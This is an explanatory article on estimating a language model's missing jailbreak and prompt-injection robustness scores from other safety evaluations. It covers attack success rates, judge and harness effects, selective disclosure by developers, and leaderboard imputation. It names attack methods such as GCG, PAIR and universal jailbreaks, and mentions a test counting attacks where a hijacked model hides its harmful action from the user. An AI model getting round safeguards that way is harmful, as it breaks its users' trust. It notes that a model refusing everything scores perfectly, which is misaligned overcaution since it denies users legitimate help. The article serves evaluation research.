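# Estimating a model's robustness score from other public safety evaluations

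## What a robustness score measures and why so many are missing

A robustness score measures how often a language model keeps to its safety rules when someone tries to make it break them. Researchers and companies publish these scores on leaderboards, public tables that rank models by their results on a shared test. Many models have no score on the test that decides the ranking, though they have results on several other safety tests. One way to fill the gap is to estimate the missing score from those results. How trustworthy the estimate is depends on what the missing score would have measured and why nobody published it.

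### What happens in a robustness test

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) uses "robustness" to mean a model's ability to stay safe despite adversarial inputs, which are inputs written to make it fail. The simplest test input is a harmful request, in which the user openly asks for something the developer's rules forbid, such as help with a crime. In the glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a jailbreak is a user's attempt to get around the restrictions on a model's output, for instance to stop it from refusing. Prompt injection, in the same glossary, exploits the way an application combines text from an untrusted source with instructions from someone more trusted, such as the application's designer. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the model reads, such as a web page or a document.

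OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, defines prompt injection more broadly. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* counts any case in which prompts alter a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, which includes most jailbreaks. Two tables with a "prompt injection" column may therefore cover different kinds of attack.

To run a test, an evaluator needs a harness, the software and settings that present the test to the model and collect its answers. A judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, then decides whether each answer counts as a successful attack. For Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, ten full-time red teamers, whose job is to attack a system to find its weaknesses, wrote the 1,000 prompts. One annotator rated each answer and another reviewed the rating. Three safety specialists then had to agree before an answer counted as "high harm",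 the only category that affected the ranking. A model is a far cheaper judge than a person, but NIST still lists the reliable use of model judges among its open questions about AI measurement.

The harness can change the score substantially, even when the model and the attack stay the same. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack against a small open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied details that a careful researcher could reasonably set either way. The attack succeeded in 77% of cases with the message formatting that Meta recommends and in 85% with the formatting in a popular software library. Storing the model's weights at lower numerical precision lowered the 77% to 71%, and leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, lowered it to 47%.

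Shared rules would narrow that spread. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, has written a best-practice document for automated evaluations, but the document excludes adversarial testing of safeguards. For now, a robustness score applies to a particular model version with its system message, filters and other settings, tested with a particular harness and judge.

### From a count of attacks to a score

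The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the model does what the attacker wants. *HarmBench* (2024), which tests models on 510 distinct harmful behaviours, reports this rate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions like this one.

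Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attacks on a model and 12 succeed. The attack success rate is 12%. Many leaderboards subtract this rate from 1 so that a higher score means a safer model. Here, the robustness score is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88.

Another 100 attacks of the same kind would probably not produce exactly 12 successes. If each attack is an independent draw from a large pool of similar attacks, the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion applies:

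√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.12 × 0.88/100) ≈ 0.032

The sampling error is about 3 points. A 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from roughly 6% to 20%, so models with quite different robustness could fall within it. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of attacks, halving it takes four times as many. At 1,000 attacks it would be about 1 point.

Most tests are much smaller than that. Beyer and colleagues put the usual jailbreak dataset at 100 to 500 prompts and found evaluations that used subsets of as few as 40. In their example, 75 successes in 150 attempts give a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. Even Scale AI's 1,000 prompts did not separate the leading models. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first with 8 violations, plus or minus 8, and the margins of the next five models all overlapped with its own. Scale AI published its margins, but NIST criticizes some presentations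 of benchmark results for leaving out error bars. NIST has since tried a more elaborate statistical model on results from 22 frontier models and reports that in many cases it quantifies the uncertainty more precisely than the simple formula.

Sampling error reflects only which attacks happened to be in the test. A judge that is too lenient with every answer adds an error that more prompts won't reduce. A success rate per attempt also differs from a success rate per task. If a single attempt works 12% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker with ten attempts succeeds at least once about 72% of the time (1 − 0.88¹⁰). Real attempts on one prompt are rarely independent, so the true figure would differ. Beyer and colleagues list confusing per-attempt and per-task rates among the common faults of safety evaluations.

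### Direct runs, proxy estimates and composite scores

The target benchmark is the test that a leaderboard uses to rank models. A direct run is a run of that benchmark on the model and configuration in question. The 0.88 above came from a direct run.

A proxy estimate is a score for the target benchmark, calculated without running the benchmark on the model. The calculation uses proxy evaluations, which are other public safety evaluations of the same model. It also requires a set of models with both proxy results and target benchmark scores, to establish how the two are related. Without a label, a reader couldn't distinguish a score of 0.88 measured over 100 attacks from an estimated score of 0.88.

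A proxy estimate predicts the result of a test, so a later direct run can show it to be wrong. People sometimes confuse proxy estimates with composite scores, which combine several results into a new number on its own scale. The summer 2026 AI Safety Index is a composite. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, and the final grades are averages of their assessments. People can dispute the choice of indicators or the experts' judgment, but no test can show that a grade was too high, because the grade doesn't predict a test result.

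### Why direct runs are missing

Testing robustness costs more than most other testing because an automated attack may need a long search for each prompt, while a knowledge test needs only one answer per question. Beyer and colleagues calculate how many forward passes two well-known attack methods need. A forward pass is a single evaluation of the network and yields about one token of text. With default settings, GCG takes 256,000 forward passes for a prompt, and PAIR takes up to 60,000, plus the judging. Over the 510 behaviours in *HarmBench*, PAIR alone could need about 30 million. Using human judges, as Scale AI's leaderboard does, saves some of the computing cost but adds wages.

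Testers may also lack the access an attack requires. GCG needs 500 backward passes per prompt, which require the model's weights, and outside testers of a closed model don't have them. Other attacks work through the ordinary interface, but a developer may restrict who can use a model or what testers may publish. New releases lack some scores simply because nobody has run the tests yet.

Old models, by contrast, can lack scores because their developers have withdrawn them. *HarmBench* can still be run on any model whose weights are public, but not on a closed model that its developer has switched off. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) tried to collect a complete table of answers from 18 frontier models, but 47,521 of 1,106,964 entries were missing, and it names unavailable model versions as a cause. Some tests are also retired, as when Scale AI marked its robustness leaderboard as deprecated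 in January 2025, with eight models on it, all from 2024 or earlier.

Scores are also missing because of what developers choose to report. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but their reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks, which include safety tests, "remains sparse". In the report's table of responsible-AI benchmarks, most cells are empty, and only one model, GPT-5.2, has a published result on the jailbreak benchmark StrongREJECT, as the trade outlet AI News points out.

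When a cell is empty, the developer may have run the test without publishing the result. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) says that developers have reasons to present their systems favourably in model cards, the documents that accompany a release, and may disclose selectively. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, describes a subtler form of selective disclosure, in which a developer publishes results only for the model with its safeguards on. This makes the model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody finds a jailbreak.

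The published score may also come from a version of the model other than the released one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, includes a question about this. When the score comes from another version, the released model still lacks a direct result, even if a table lists a score for it.

### Three kinds of missing data

Some of these reasons cause more problems than others for anyone estimating the missing scores. Statisticians classify missing data by what makes a value more or less likely to be missing.

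Data are missing completely at random when the chance that a score is missing has nothing to do with the model or its score. For example, a leaderboard operator might queue 40 models for testing and lose five arbitrary runs when a server fails overnight. The 35 models with results are still a fair sample of the 40, so the operator has less data but the loss introduces no bias.

Data are called, somewhat confusingly, "missing at random" when the chance of a gap depends only on values that one can observe. *Had enough of experts?* (2024), a study of language models as a source of missing data, uses this definition. Suppose the operator tests only models below a certain price per token. Expensive models then have no score, and they may well be more robust than cheap ones, so the table's average could understate how robust models are overall. Because prices are public, an estimator could correct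 for this by comparing models of similar price if the operator had tested a random half of the expensive ones. With none tested, the correction has to extend a pattern from cheap models to expensive ones, which is less reliable even though the data are still missing at random. The newest models on a leaderboard often present the same problem.

*Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) defines data as missing not at random when the chance of a gap depends on unobserved values. This happens on a leaderboard when a developer runs the test, dislikes the score and leaves it out. In a hypothetical example, five models have identical results on every other public safety test, but their attack success rates on the target benchmark are 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 40%. If their developers publish only rates below 20%, a reader sees three results with an average of 10% and reasonably estimates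 10% for the two missing ones, whose true average is 35%. A bigger table with the same publication habits would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

It is impossible to tell from the table alone which kind of gap it has, because that would require the missing scores. Anyone estimating the scores has to find out how the results came to be published, or run the test on some of the models that lack scores.

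The same problem can occur inside a single run. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists slow connections, exceeded rate limits and safety refusals together as causes of empty answers that are missing completely at random. For a capability test this may do little harm. In a robustness test a refusal is a result, since it means that the attack failed. Take the 100 attacks with 12 successes again, and suppose a safety filter returned nothing in 20 of the other 88. An evaluator who drops the empty answers reports 12 out of 80, or 15%, and makes the model look worse than it was. (The paper does treat items that trigger a model's safety mechanisms as a separate case, under missing not at random, which seems the better place for them here.)

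### The question a proxy estimate answers

A proxy estimate is only a prediction of the score a model would get on a given test in a given configuration. That score has a definite value even if nobody ever runs the test. If the estimate was 0.88 and a later direct run gives 0.79, the estimate was 9 points too high, give or take the run's sampling error.

A direct run does not show whether the model is safe, either. Yu and colleagues object that the language used about benchmarks confuses resistance to specific prompts with general safety. They want evaluators to call the result an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", because readers may apply a probability to ordinary use. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, 170 test only for predefined risks, and only 36 distinguish harms by severity. When they combined failure rates with estimates of how common the relevant situations are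 in practice, the implied risk could differ about tenfold between systems with similar scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* states that automated benchmarks suit evaluators who are short of time, expertise or money, but cannot meet every objective.

A high robustness score can come from a fault. If a test consists only of attacks, a model that refuses every request, including harmless ones, scores 1.0, and a proxy estimate of 1.0 would be exactly right.

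## How leaderboards fill missing scores today

Most cells in public tables of benchmark results are empty. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. The fill rate, the share of model-and-benchmark pairs with a real result, was 10.3%. It was 64.2% for 14 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, which evaluates models itself.

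When scores are missing, a leaderboard operator can average the scores that exist, fill each gap with a cautious value, predict the missing score, or rank only tested models. The best-documented examples of the first three come from general-capability leaderboards, which combine many tests of skills such as coding and mathematics into one composite score.

### Averaging the scores that exist

The simplest rule takes whatever scores a model has and spreads the weights of the missing benchmarks over the rest:

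composite = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is the model's score on benchmark i, wᵢ is that benchmark's weight, and both sums run only over benchmarks with a score. The result is a renormalised average. It equals the average you would get by filling every gap with the model's own mean, because adding values equal to an average doesn't change it. A model that scored 90 on an easy test and has no score on a hard one therefore ranks level with a model that scored 90 on both.

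BenchLM, a leaderboard site for general capability, illustrated the problem in July 2026 with a toy table in which a model gains 15 points because some results are not published. Two scores can produce the same gap, since a model with published scores of 90 and 60 averages 75, while one with only the 90 published gets 90. In general, leaving out a benchmark of weight w raises the composite by w(A − s)/(1 − w), where A is the average with everything included and s is the omitted score. Omitting any score below the model's own average therefore raises its composite, even if that score is the best anyone has achieved on the test.

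On BenchLM, Qwen3.7 Max ranked below Qwen3.7 Plus, although Max had won 27 of the 32 benchmarks that the two models shared. Averaging over different sets of benchmarks can cause this kind of reversal, because extra results on hard tests lower a model's average. Alibaba makes both models, and uneven coverage is enough to explain the reversal without one developer outmanoeuvring another.

One repair keeps the averaging but corrects for difficulty. Lin and Lin fit a curve for each benchmark that gives the expected score at each level of overall ability, then find the ability that best matches a model's available scores. A 60 on a hard test can then count for as much as a 90 on an easy one. To test the method, they hid whole families of related benchmarks and predicted how the models would rank on them. Among models with at least three scores on a core list of ten benchmarks, the average rank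 correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.839. Plain averaging, with each score expressed relative to other models' scores on the same benchmark, reached 0.827. When Lin and Lin also included models with only one score on the core list, the figures were 0.802 and 0.765.

So an operator can remove much of the unfairness with little effort by standardising each benchmark before averaging. Neither version deals with deliberate omission, though. A developer can still raise a model's estimated ability by leaving out a score that is low for a model of that ability, and Lin and Lin could only test their method on published scores.

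### Filling with a cautious value

BenchLM's first remedy was a half-and-half fill, which changed 170 of its 272 scores. For example, suppose a leaderboard fills the missing score of the earlier model with a single 90, taking half from the model's own average and half from a low reference value of 40. The missing score becomes 65, and the composite drops from 90 to 77.5, close to the 75 of the model that published both results.

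Ten days later BenchLM stopped filling in missing scores and widened the uncertainty range instead. This is easier to defend as a statement of what is known, because a wider range doesn't presume that the missing scores are bad. But it may do less to discourage developers from withholding results. A developer loses no places by withholding a result if the leaderboard still sorts by the central score. Sorting by the lower end of the wider range would affect the ranking in much the same way as a cautious fill.

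How low a fill must be to remove the advantage of withholding results depends on what developers know. In the example of selective publication, the five hypothetical models have robustness scores of 95, 90, 85, 70 and 60 out of 100. If the leaderboard fills gaps with 80, the average of all five, the developers of the models scoring 70 and 60 gain by withholding their results. If it uses 65, the average of those two, the developer of the model scoring 70 does better by publishing. Only the developer of the model scoring 60 still gains by withholding, and lowering the fill to 60 removes that advantage. Economists call this process unravelling.

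The argument assumes that every developer has already run the test and can publish the result at no cost. When nobody has run the test, a low fill penalises developers without a testing budget and models too new to have been tested. If an untested model would have scored 90, a fill of 60 is 30 points too low. Using a low fill means accepting that error to discourage other developers from hiding results.

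In *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) warn that the usual ways of handling missing scores, such as discarding data or ignoring certain tasks, can bias an evaluation. Their method converts scores to ranks and considers every place an untested system could take, so it doesn't need to fill in a value. If system A beat system B and nobody tested C, C could come first, second or last. C beats A in one of these three orders and beats B in two, and the method counts those fractions in the overall ranking.

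C ends up in the middle on that task. This placement is reasonable if the reason for C's missing score is unknown, and it needs no assumption about the benchmark's scale. But a developer whose system would have come last still benefits from a missing score.

### Whether unreported scores are worse

BenchLM claims that unreported scores are worse on average. If so, filling a gap with a score somewhat below the model's other results makes the table more accurate, as well as discouraging omission. If not, it biases the table against every model with missing scores.

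Neither of BenchLM's two examples supports the claim. In the toy table, BenchLM assumes that the missing score is poor. The Qwen reversal shows that uneven coverage distorts an average, whatever the missing scores would have been.

When judging whether missing scores are worse, the useful comparison for prediction is with the score expected from the model's other results and the difficulty of the test. The model's average is a less useful baseline because it ignores that difficulty. Developers may omit a hard new benchmark on which every model does badly, and the missing score would then be below the model's average but normal for a model of its ability. They may also stop reporting an old test on which every recent model scores close to 100%, in which case the missing score would be above the average.

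There is good evidence that developers choose which scores to publish when the rules let them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. The site let a few preferred providers test several variants privately and publish only the score they chose. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score found by about 100 points. Private submissions to the real arena showed that entering several variants could help even when the underlying models were identical, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

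The Arena results concern selection among versions of a model. A developer choosing benchmarks for a launch table faces a similar temptation to pick the favorable ones, but the results don't measure how often developers do this or how large the effect is.

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tried to measure the effect in benchmark tables, using data from Papers with Code, a public archive of research results. The method, which comes from econometrics, fits one equation for whether a result gets published and another for the score, and estimates the correlation between their unexplained parts. A positive correlation would mean that results tend to get published when they are better than the other data predict, which is what BenchLM's claim implies.

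The attempt failed. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation hit its limit of plus or minus 1, a sign that the data could not determine it. The remaining estimates differed even in sign. One pair of image benchmarks gave 0.87, while machine translation gave −0.90, which would mean that unusually poor results were more likely to be published. Howe presents these figures as a warning about method and concludes that the data do not identify the selection bias in leaderboard averages.

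Identifying it this way requires an instrument, a variable that affects whether a result appears but not the score itself. Howe suggests page limits at publication venues and the release dates of datasets. In simulated data with strong selection, one version of the method had an average error in the worst-affected region of 0.002 with an instrument and 0.778 without one. The random noise in the data had a standard deviation of 0.5.

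A more direct test would pick empty cells at random, predict their scores, then run the benchmarks and compare. Roughly 50 runs might be enough. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predict missing capability scores from a model's other scores with a median error of 4.6 points. If the errors were roughly normal, their standard deviation would be about 6.8 points, and the average error over 50 independent runs would have a standard error of about 1 point. It would then be fairly easy to detect if scores fell short of predictions by an average of 3 points. Robustness scores may well be harder to predict, in which case the number of runs needed would grow with the square of the error.

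An easier check compares the predictions with results that outside testers later publish for benchmarks the developer left out. Around half of the scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected come from a source other than the model's provider, so data for this check exist. But they note that a change of harness can move a score by more than 5 points, so a shortfall of 3 points could come from the harness alone.

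BenchLM's claim is plausible but will remain unproven until someone runs one of these tests. An operator who wants to fill missing scores cautiously can still defend doing so as a rule that encourages disclosure, but shouldn't present the filled scores as unbiased estimates.

### Predicting the missing score

RankedAGI, another leaderboard of general capability, predicts each missing score separately. It covers 212 models and 72 benchmarks and has real results for 16% of the model-benchmark pairs. Real results make up between 16% and 24% of the data behind its composites for coding, agentic tasks, reasoning and mathematics, and 52% of the data behind its overall composite.

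The site first converts all results to a common scale, since some benchmarks report percentages and others report ratings or sums of money. It then makes two estimates for each empty cell.

The local estimate uses the models whose results on shared benchmarks agree most closely with those of the model missing a score. It averages their scores on the target benchmark, giving closer matches more weight, and corrects for how much stronger or weaker the model missing a score tends to be. The global estimate uses a single statistical model of the whole table, which combines each model's general strength with its tendency to do better on some kinds of benchmark than others.

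RankedAGI blends the two, relying more on similar models where many models have a result on the benchmark and more on the whole table where few do. It also uses the global estimate as a floor for strong models. This corrects a fault in its older method, which used only the nearest models and so let weaker ones pull a strong model's estimate down. Similar models can now raise a strong model's estimate above the global estimate but can't lower it below that, even if all of them did unexpectedly badly on the test.

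Each estimate carries a confidence between 0 and 1. This is a measure of how much evidence supports the estimate, based on the number of similar models, the coverage of the benchmark and how well the model fits the general pattern. It isn't the probability that the estimate is right. RankedAGI leaves estimates with a confidence below 0.35 out of the composite and gives the others a reduced weight:

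trust = 0.75 × confidence

A real result has a trust of 1, so an estimate counts for at most three quarters as much. Suppose a composite combines a real score of 0.80 with an estimate of 0.60 that has a confidence of 0.6, and the two sources otherwise have equal weight. The estimate's trust is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, and the weighted average is (0.80 + 0.45 × 0.60)/1.45 ≈ 0.74. If the estimate counted as much as the real score, the average would be 0.70. A final step pulls the composite towards a preset score, more strongly when there is less evidence, so the method also includes something like a cautious or neutral fill.

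RankedAGI gives no derivation for the 0.35 or the 0.75, so they are best read as design choices. It checks its estimates by hiding results it already has and predicting them. Some of these checks are demanding, such as hiding the top score on a benchmark. A change to the method goes live only if it lowers the error. The site reports that the current version beats the previous one on every check, but it doesn't publish the size of the errors, so readers can't tell whether a typical estimate is off by 2 points or 15.

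The checks also use only published results, so they can't detect whether unpublished results tend to be worse. RankedAGI says that estimates cannot push a model above what its results on related benchmarks support, but if the developer published only its good results on those benchmarks, that limit is also too high.

BenchLM and RankedAGI each describe their own methods, and there seems to be no outside check of either. Zeng and Papailiopoulos released their data, code and error figures, which makes their method, BenchPress, easier to check. BenchPress also predicts scores from patterns across a whole table, though they present it as a tool for deciding which tests to run.

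Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with a table of 188 models and 316 benchmarks in which 7.6% of the scores were filled in. After merging near-duplicates, they kept only models with at least 15 results and benchmarks with results for at least 8 models. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the scores filled in. The median error of 4.6 points applies to this better-covered subset, which would have excluded a new model with three published results. They caution that the method predicts a score by extrapolating from the public table, and that a controlled run under a single configuration might give a different one.

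Predicting missing scores changes a developer's incentive to withhold results but doesn't remove it. A developer that knows its score still gains by withholding it whenever the predicted score is higher, after allowing for the reduced weight given to predictions. This gain shrinks as predictions become more accurate.

### Ranking only tested models

An operator can also leave untested models out. According to its *Data Sources & Methodology*, RankedAGI does this in its rankings on individual benchmarks, where it skips a model without data "without penalty". On a board with a single robustness test, this rule avoids estimation error, and the main question is who decides which models get tested.

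FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, makes that decision itself for its AI Security Leaderboard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its announcement of 29 July, ranks four models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a reusable attack that succeeds on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. The domains are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. According to the accompanying technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the testers made 1,000 attacks by randomly combining known techniques, and an experienced red teamer designed another 500. The testers tried every attack on a small set of requests, then tried only those that did well on larger sets and finally on all 72 requests in a domain.

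| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The last two rows show another way to handle an unknown number. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model, so it reports a statistical lower bound on the cost and notes that the result covers only the attacks it ran. The dollar figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

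All four models faced the same attacks and requests, but their settings differed somewhat, although the announcement describes the conditions as identical. FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June and the other three in the week of 13 July. Answers were limited to 8,192 tokens for Gemini, 30,000 for Grok 4.5 and 128,000 for the other two. In the first stage, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning level, while Grok and Gemini ran at a high one. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the difference in reasoning level should have worked against Claude and GPT, the two models that came out best. It's unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

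FAR.AI's automated judge is a larger source of error. Compared with human labels, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. At those rates, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would be counted as working on about 69%, below the 75% threshold, so the counts in the table are probably too low. Timm and colleagues compared the judge's error rates across models and concluded that the errors don't affect the relative results.

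FAR.AI chooses the models on this leaderboard and accesses them through the providers' ordinary APIs, so developers can't improve their position by withholding a result. But the leaderboard ranks only four models, all closed, so it doesn't help someone considering an open-weight model. MLCommons, an industry consortium, tested 39 systems for version 0.5 of its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark. None scored better for resistance to jailbreaks than for safety under ordinary prompts. MLCommons removed the systems' names from the results, so readers can't look up a particular model.

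F5 Labs is the research arm of a security company, and its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* also appear to rely on the company's own tests. No safety or security leaderboard seems to document robustness estimates derived from other public evaluations. Anyone making such an estimate is borrowing a method from capability leaderboards, and according to RankedAGI, its own estimates are most reliable for benchmarks that behave like measures of general capability.

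Robustness doesn't always behave that way. The best models score up to about 98 on CASI, F5's index of resistance to common prompt injections and jailbreaks. In August 2026, F5 Labs reported that Grok 4.5 had the highest capability score of any xAI model on its leaderboard but the lowest CASI score of any model, 45.20. Its predecessor, Grok 4.3, had scored 70.28. In a later edition of the leaderboard, Grok 4.7 scored 93.31 at its high setting. Filling each gap with the previous model's score would have overestimated Grok 4.5 by 25 points and underestimated Grok 4.7 by 48. However, this is one unusually erratic family, and F5 may have changed its tests between editions.

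## Collecting public results and making them comparable

When a model family's scores fluctuate, as Grok's did on CASI, readers need the details of each run to tell whether the model or the test changed. Anyone estimating a robustness score needs those details for every result in the table, because any mismatch between results carries over into the estimate.

### What to record for each result

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared format for evaluation results and presents more than 200,000 results collected in it. Each record includes who ran the evaluation, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and whether a higher score is better. Unknown settings are marked as missing rather than filled in with defaults. Missing settings can matter a great deal. For example, published scores for LLaMA 65B on the knowledge test MMLU include both 63.7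 and 48.8 because the evaluations used different harnesses.

Most public results omit details of how the model was run. Averaged over the 31 source formats in the collection, only 23% of results include the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and 27% name the platform that served the model.

A robustness result also needs details of the attack and any added safeguards. Here is a record for one result from the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document Anthropic published with the model. The test, from the security company Gray Swan, measures indirect prompt injection.

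| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Opus 5 |
| Reasoning setting | Extended thinking on |
| System prompt | Not stated |
| Added safeguards | None |
| Test and edition | Gray Swan IPI benchmark, first quarter of 2026, 28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks |
| Harness | Not stated |
| Judge | Not stated |
| Attempts and result | 0.2% success in 1 attempt, 2.0% within 15; lower is better |
| Date | Published July 2026; date of run not stated |
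| Source | Anthropic, testing its own model |

Filling the blanks in the record from related work can mean guessing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the public competition that the benchmark builds on. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. Anthropic may have kept that rule for the benchmark, but entering it in the record would be a guess.

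### Removing copies of one run

Results from a single run can enter the table through several sources. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and four other models, all taken from version 1.16.0 of HELM Safety, a set of safety tests run at Stanford. Schneier's blog post *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Opus 5 results above. Both pages repeat results from existing runs, so neither adds a new result.

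Counting copies of the same result as separate runs makes an estimate look more certain than it is. If a run has a sampling error of 3 points, the average of three independent runs has an error of about 1.7 points, but the average of three copies of one run still has an error of 3 points.

The safest way to find duplicate scores is to trace each one to the people who ran the test. If that fails, identical figures for the same model and settings usually indicate a copy. For example, Anthropic's cards of May and July 2026 both give 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser test, so the later card probably repeats the earlier result. A second run of the same test should stay in the table because it shows how much results vary. Batzner and colleagues therefore give every run its own identifier and let whoever analyses the data remove duplicates.

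An estimator should use either an average or its component scores, but not both, because using both counts the same results twice. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's HELM Safety average of 0.97 already includes its *HarmBench* score of 0.92.

### One name, several tests

The original *HarmBench* evaluation applies 16 attack methods to harmful requests and uses a classifier built on Llama-2-13B to judge the answers. HELM's version gives the model the requests directly and uses its own judge, so it measures whether a model refuses plain harmful requests rather than whether it still refuses under attack.

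Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, tested nine models on plain requests and on the same requests with text added by the automated attack GCG. They reused GCG prompts instead of attacking each model afresh. Scores were 25.9% worse on average under attack, but the loss ranged from about 10% to 56%. Claude 3 Haiku scored higher than GPT-4o mini on plain requests (0.913 to 0.849) but lower on attacked ones (0.625 to 0.765). These are old models, but subtracting a fixed amount from their plain-request scores would not have given their scores under attack.

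HELM's versions of two other safety tests also differ from the originals. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests*, HELM runs that test without a system prompt, while its creators tested each model under two settings. According to the lab's *XSTest*, that test's creators graded answers on a four-level scale, using two people and a GPT-4 judge.

The choice of judge can change a score even when the prompts and attacks are the same. Beyer and colleagues had two common judges grade more than 5 million answers, and the attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models. Because the gap depends on the model, subtracting a constant from one judge's scores won't make them comparable to the other's.

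The prompt injection results are also hard to compare. In the competition, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts. In Anthropic's card, the rate for a single attempt against Opus 4.8 is also 0.5%, but the two models may not be equally robust because the tests differed. People in the competition wrote attacks with live feedback, mostly against models with thinking turned off. Anthropic used a fixed set of attacks, chosen because they worked on several models, and turned thinking on.

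The competition's own rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack repeatedly before submitting it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

### Putting scores in the same direction

VentureBeat compared a robustness score from OpenAI with attack success rates from Anthropic. OpenAI's score for GPT-5.5 was 0.963, which converts to an attack success rate of 3.7%. Anthropic happens to report the same rate, 3.70%, for Opus 5 in a browser without safeguards. OpenAI's figure covers known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services, while Anthropic's covers attacks by professional red teamers in 129 browser environments. After the conversion, lower is better for both results, but they still belong in separate columns because the tests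 differ.

Subtraction works less well for graded scores. On one Scale AI leaderboard, judges answer a list of questions about each response. The response's harm score is the percentage of questions that most judges answer with "yes", and the published figure is the average over all attacks. A published score of 20 could mean that the model gave fully harmful answers to a fifth of the attacks or slightly harmful answers to all of them, and subtracting it from 100 doesn't distinguish between the two.

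Some scores can't be used to compare robustness without more data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentDojo* ranks agents by a single accuracy figure that covers both ordinary tasks and tasks under attack. An agent with a low figure may be easy to hijack or just bad at the tasks. An estimator would have to use the item-level results to calculate a rate for the attacked tasks alone.

### One attempt and many

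If an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵. Anthropic publishes both the one-attempt and the 15-attempt rate for several models, so we can check this conversion.

| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15, published | Within 15, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
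| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The formula's result is too high every time. Rounding doesn't explain this, because even if Opus 5's 0.2% were really 0.15%, the formula would give 2.2%.

This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose the attacker has a 5% chance per attempt in 10 of 100 scenarios and no chance in the other 90. The average one-attempt rate is 0.5%, the same as for Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, the attacker succeeds in about 54% of the 10 weak scenarios and none of the others, which is 5.4% of all scenarios. The simple formula wrongly counts each further attempt on the 90 safe scenarios as another chance to succeed.

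Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities with two parameters, α and β. The average one-attempt rate is α/(α + β), and the chance that N attempts all fail is

∏ (β + j)/(α + β + j), for j from 0 to N − 1

Opus 4.8's two published rates fit α ≈ 0.095 and β ≈ 19. If Opus 5 has the same α + β, which determines how unevenly the risk is spread, its 0.2% rate converts to about 2.2%, close to the published 2.0%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same assumption gives about 30%, but the published figure is 20%. So a conversion fitted to one developer's models can be badly wrong for another's.

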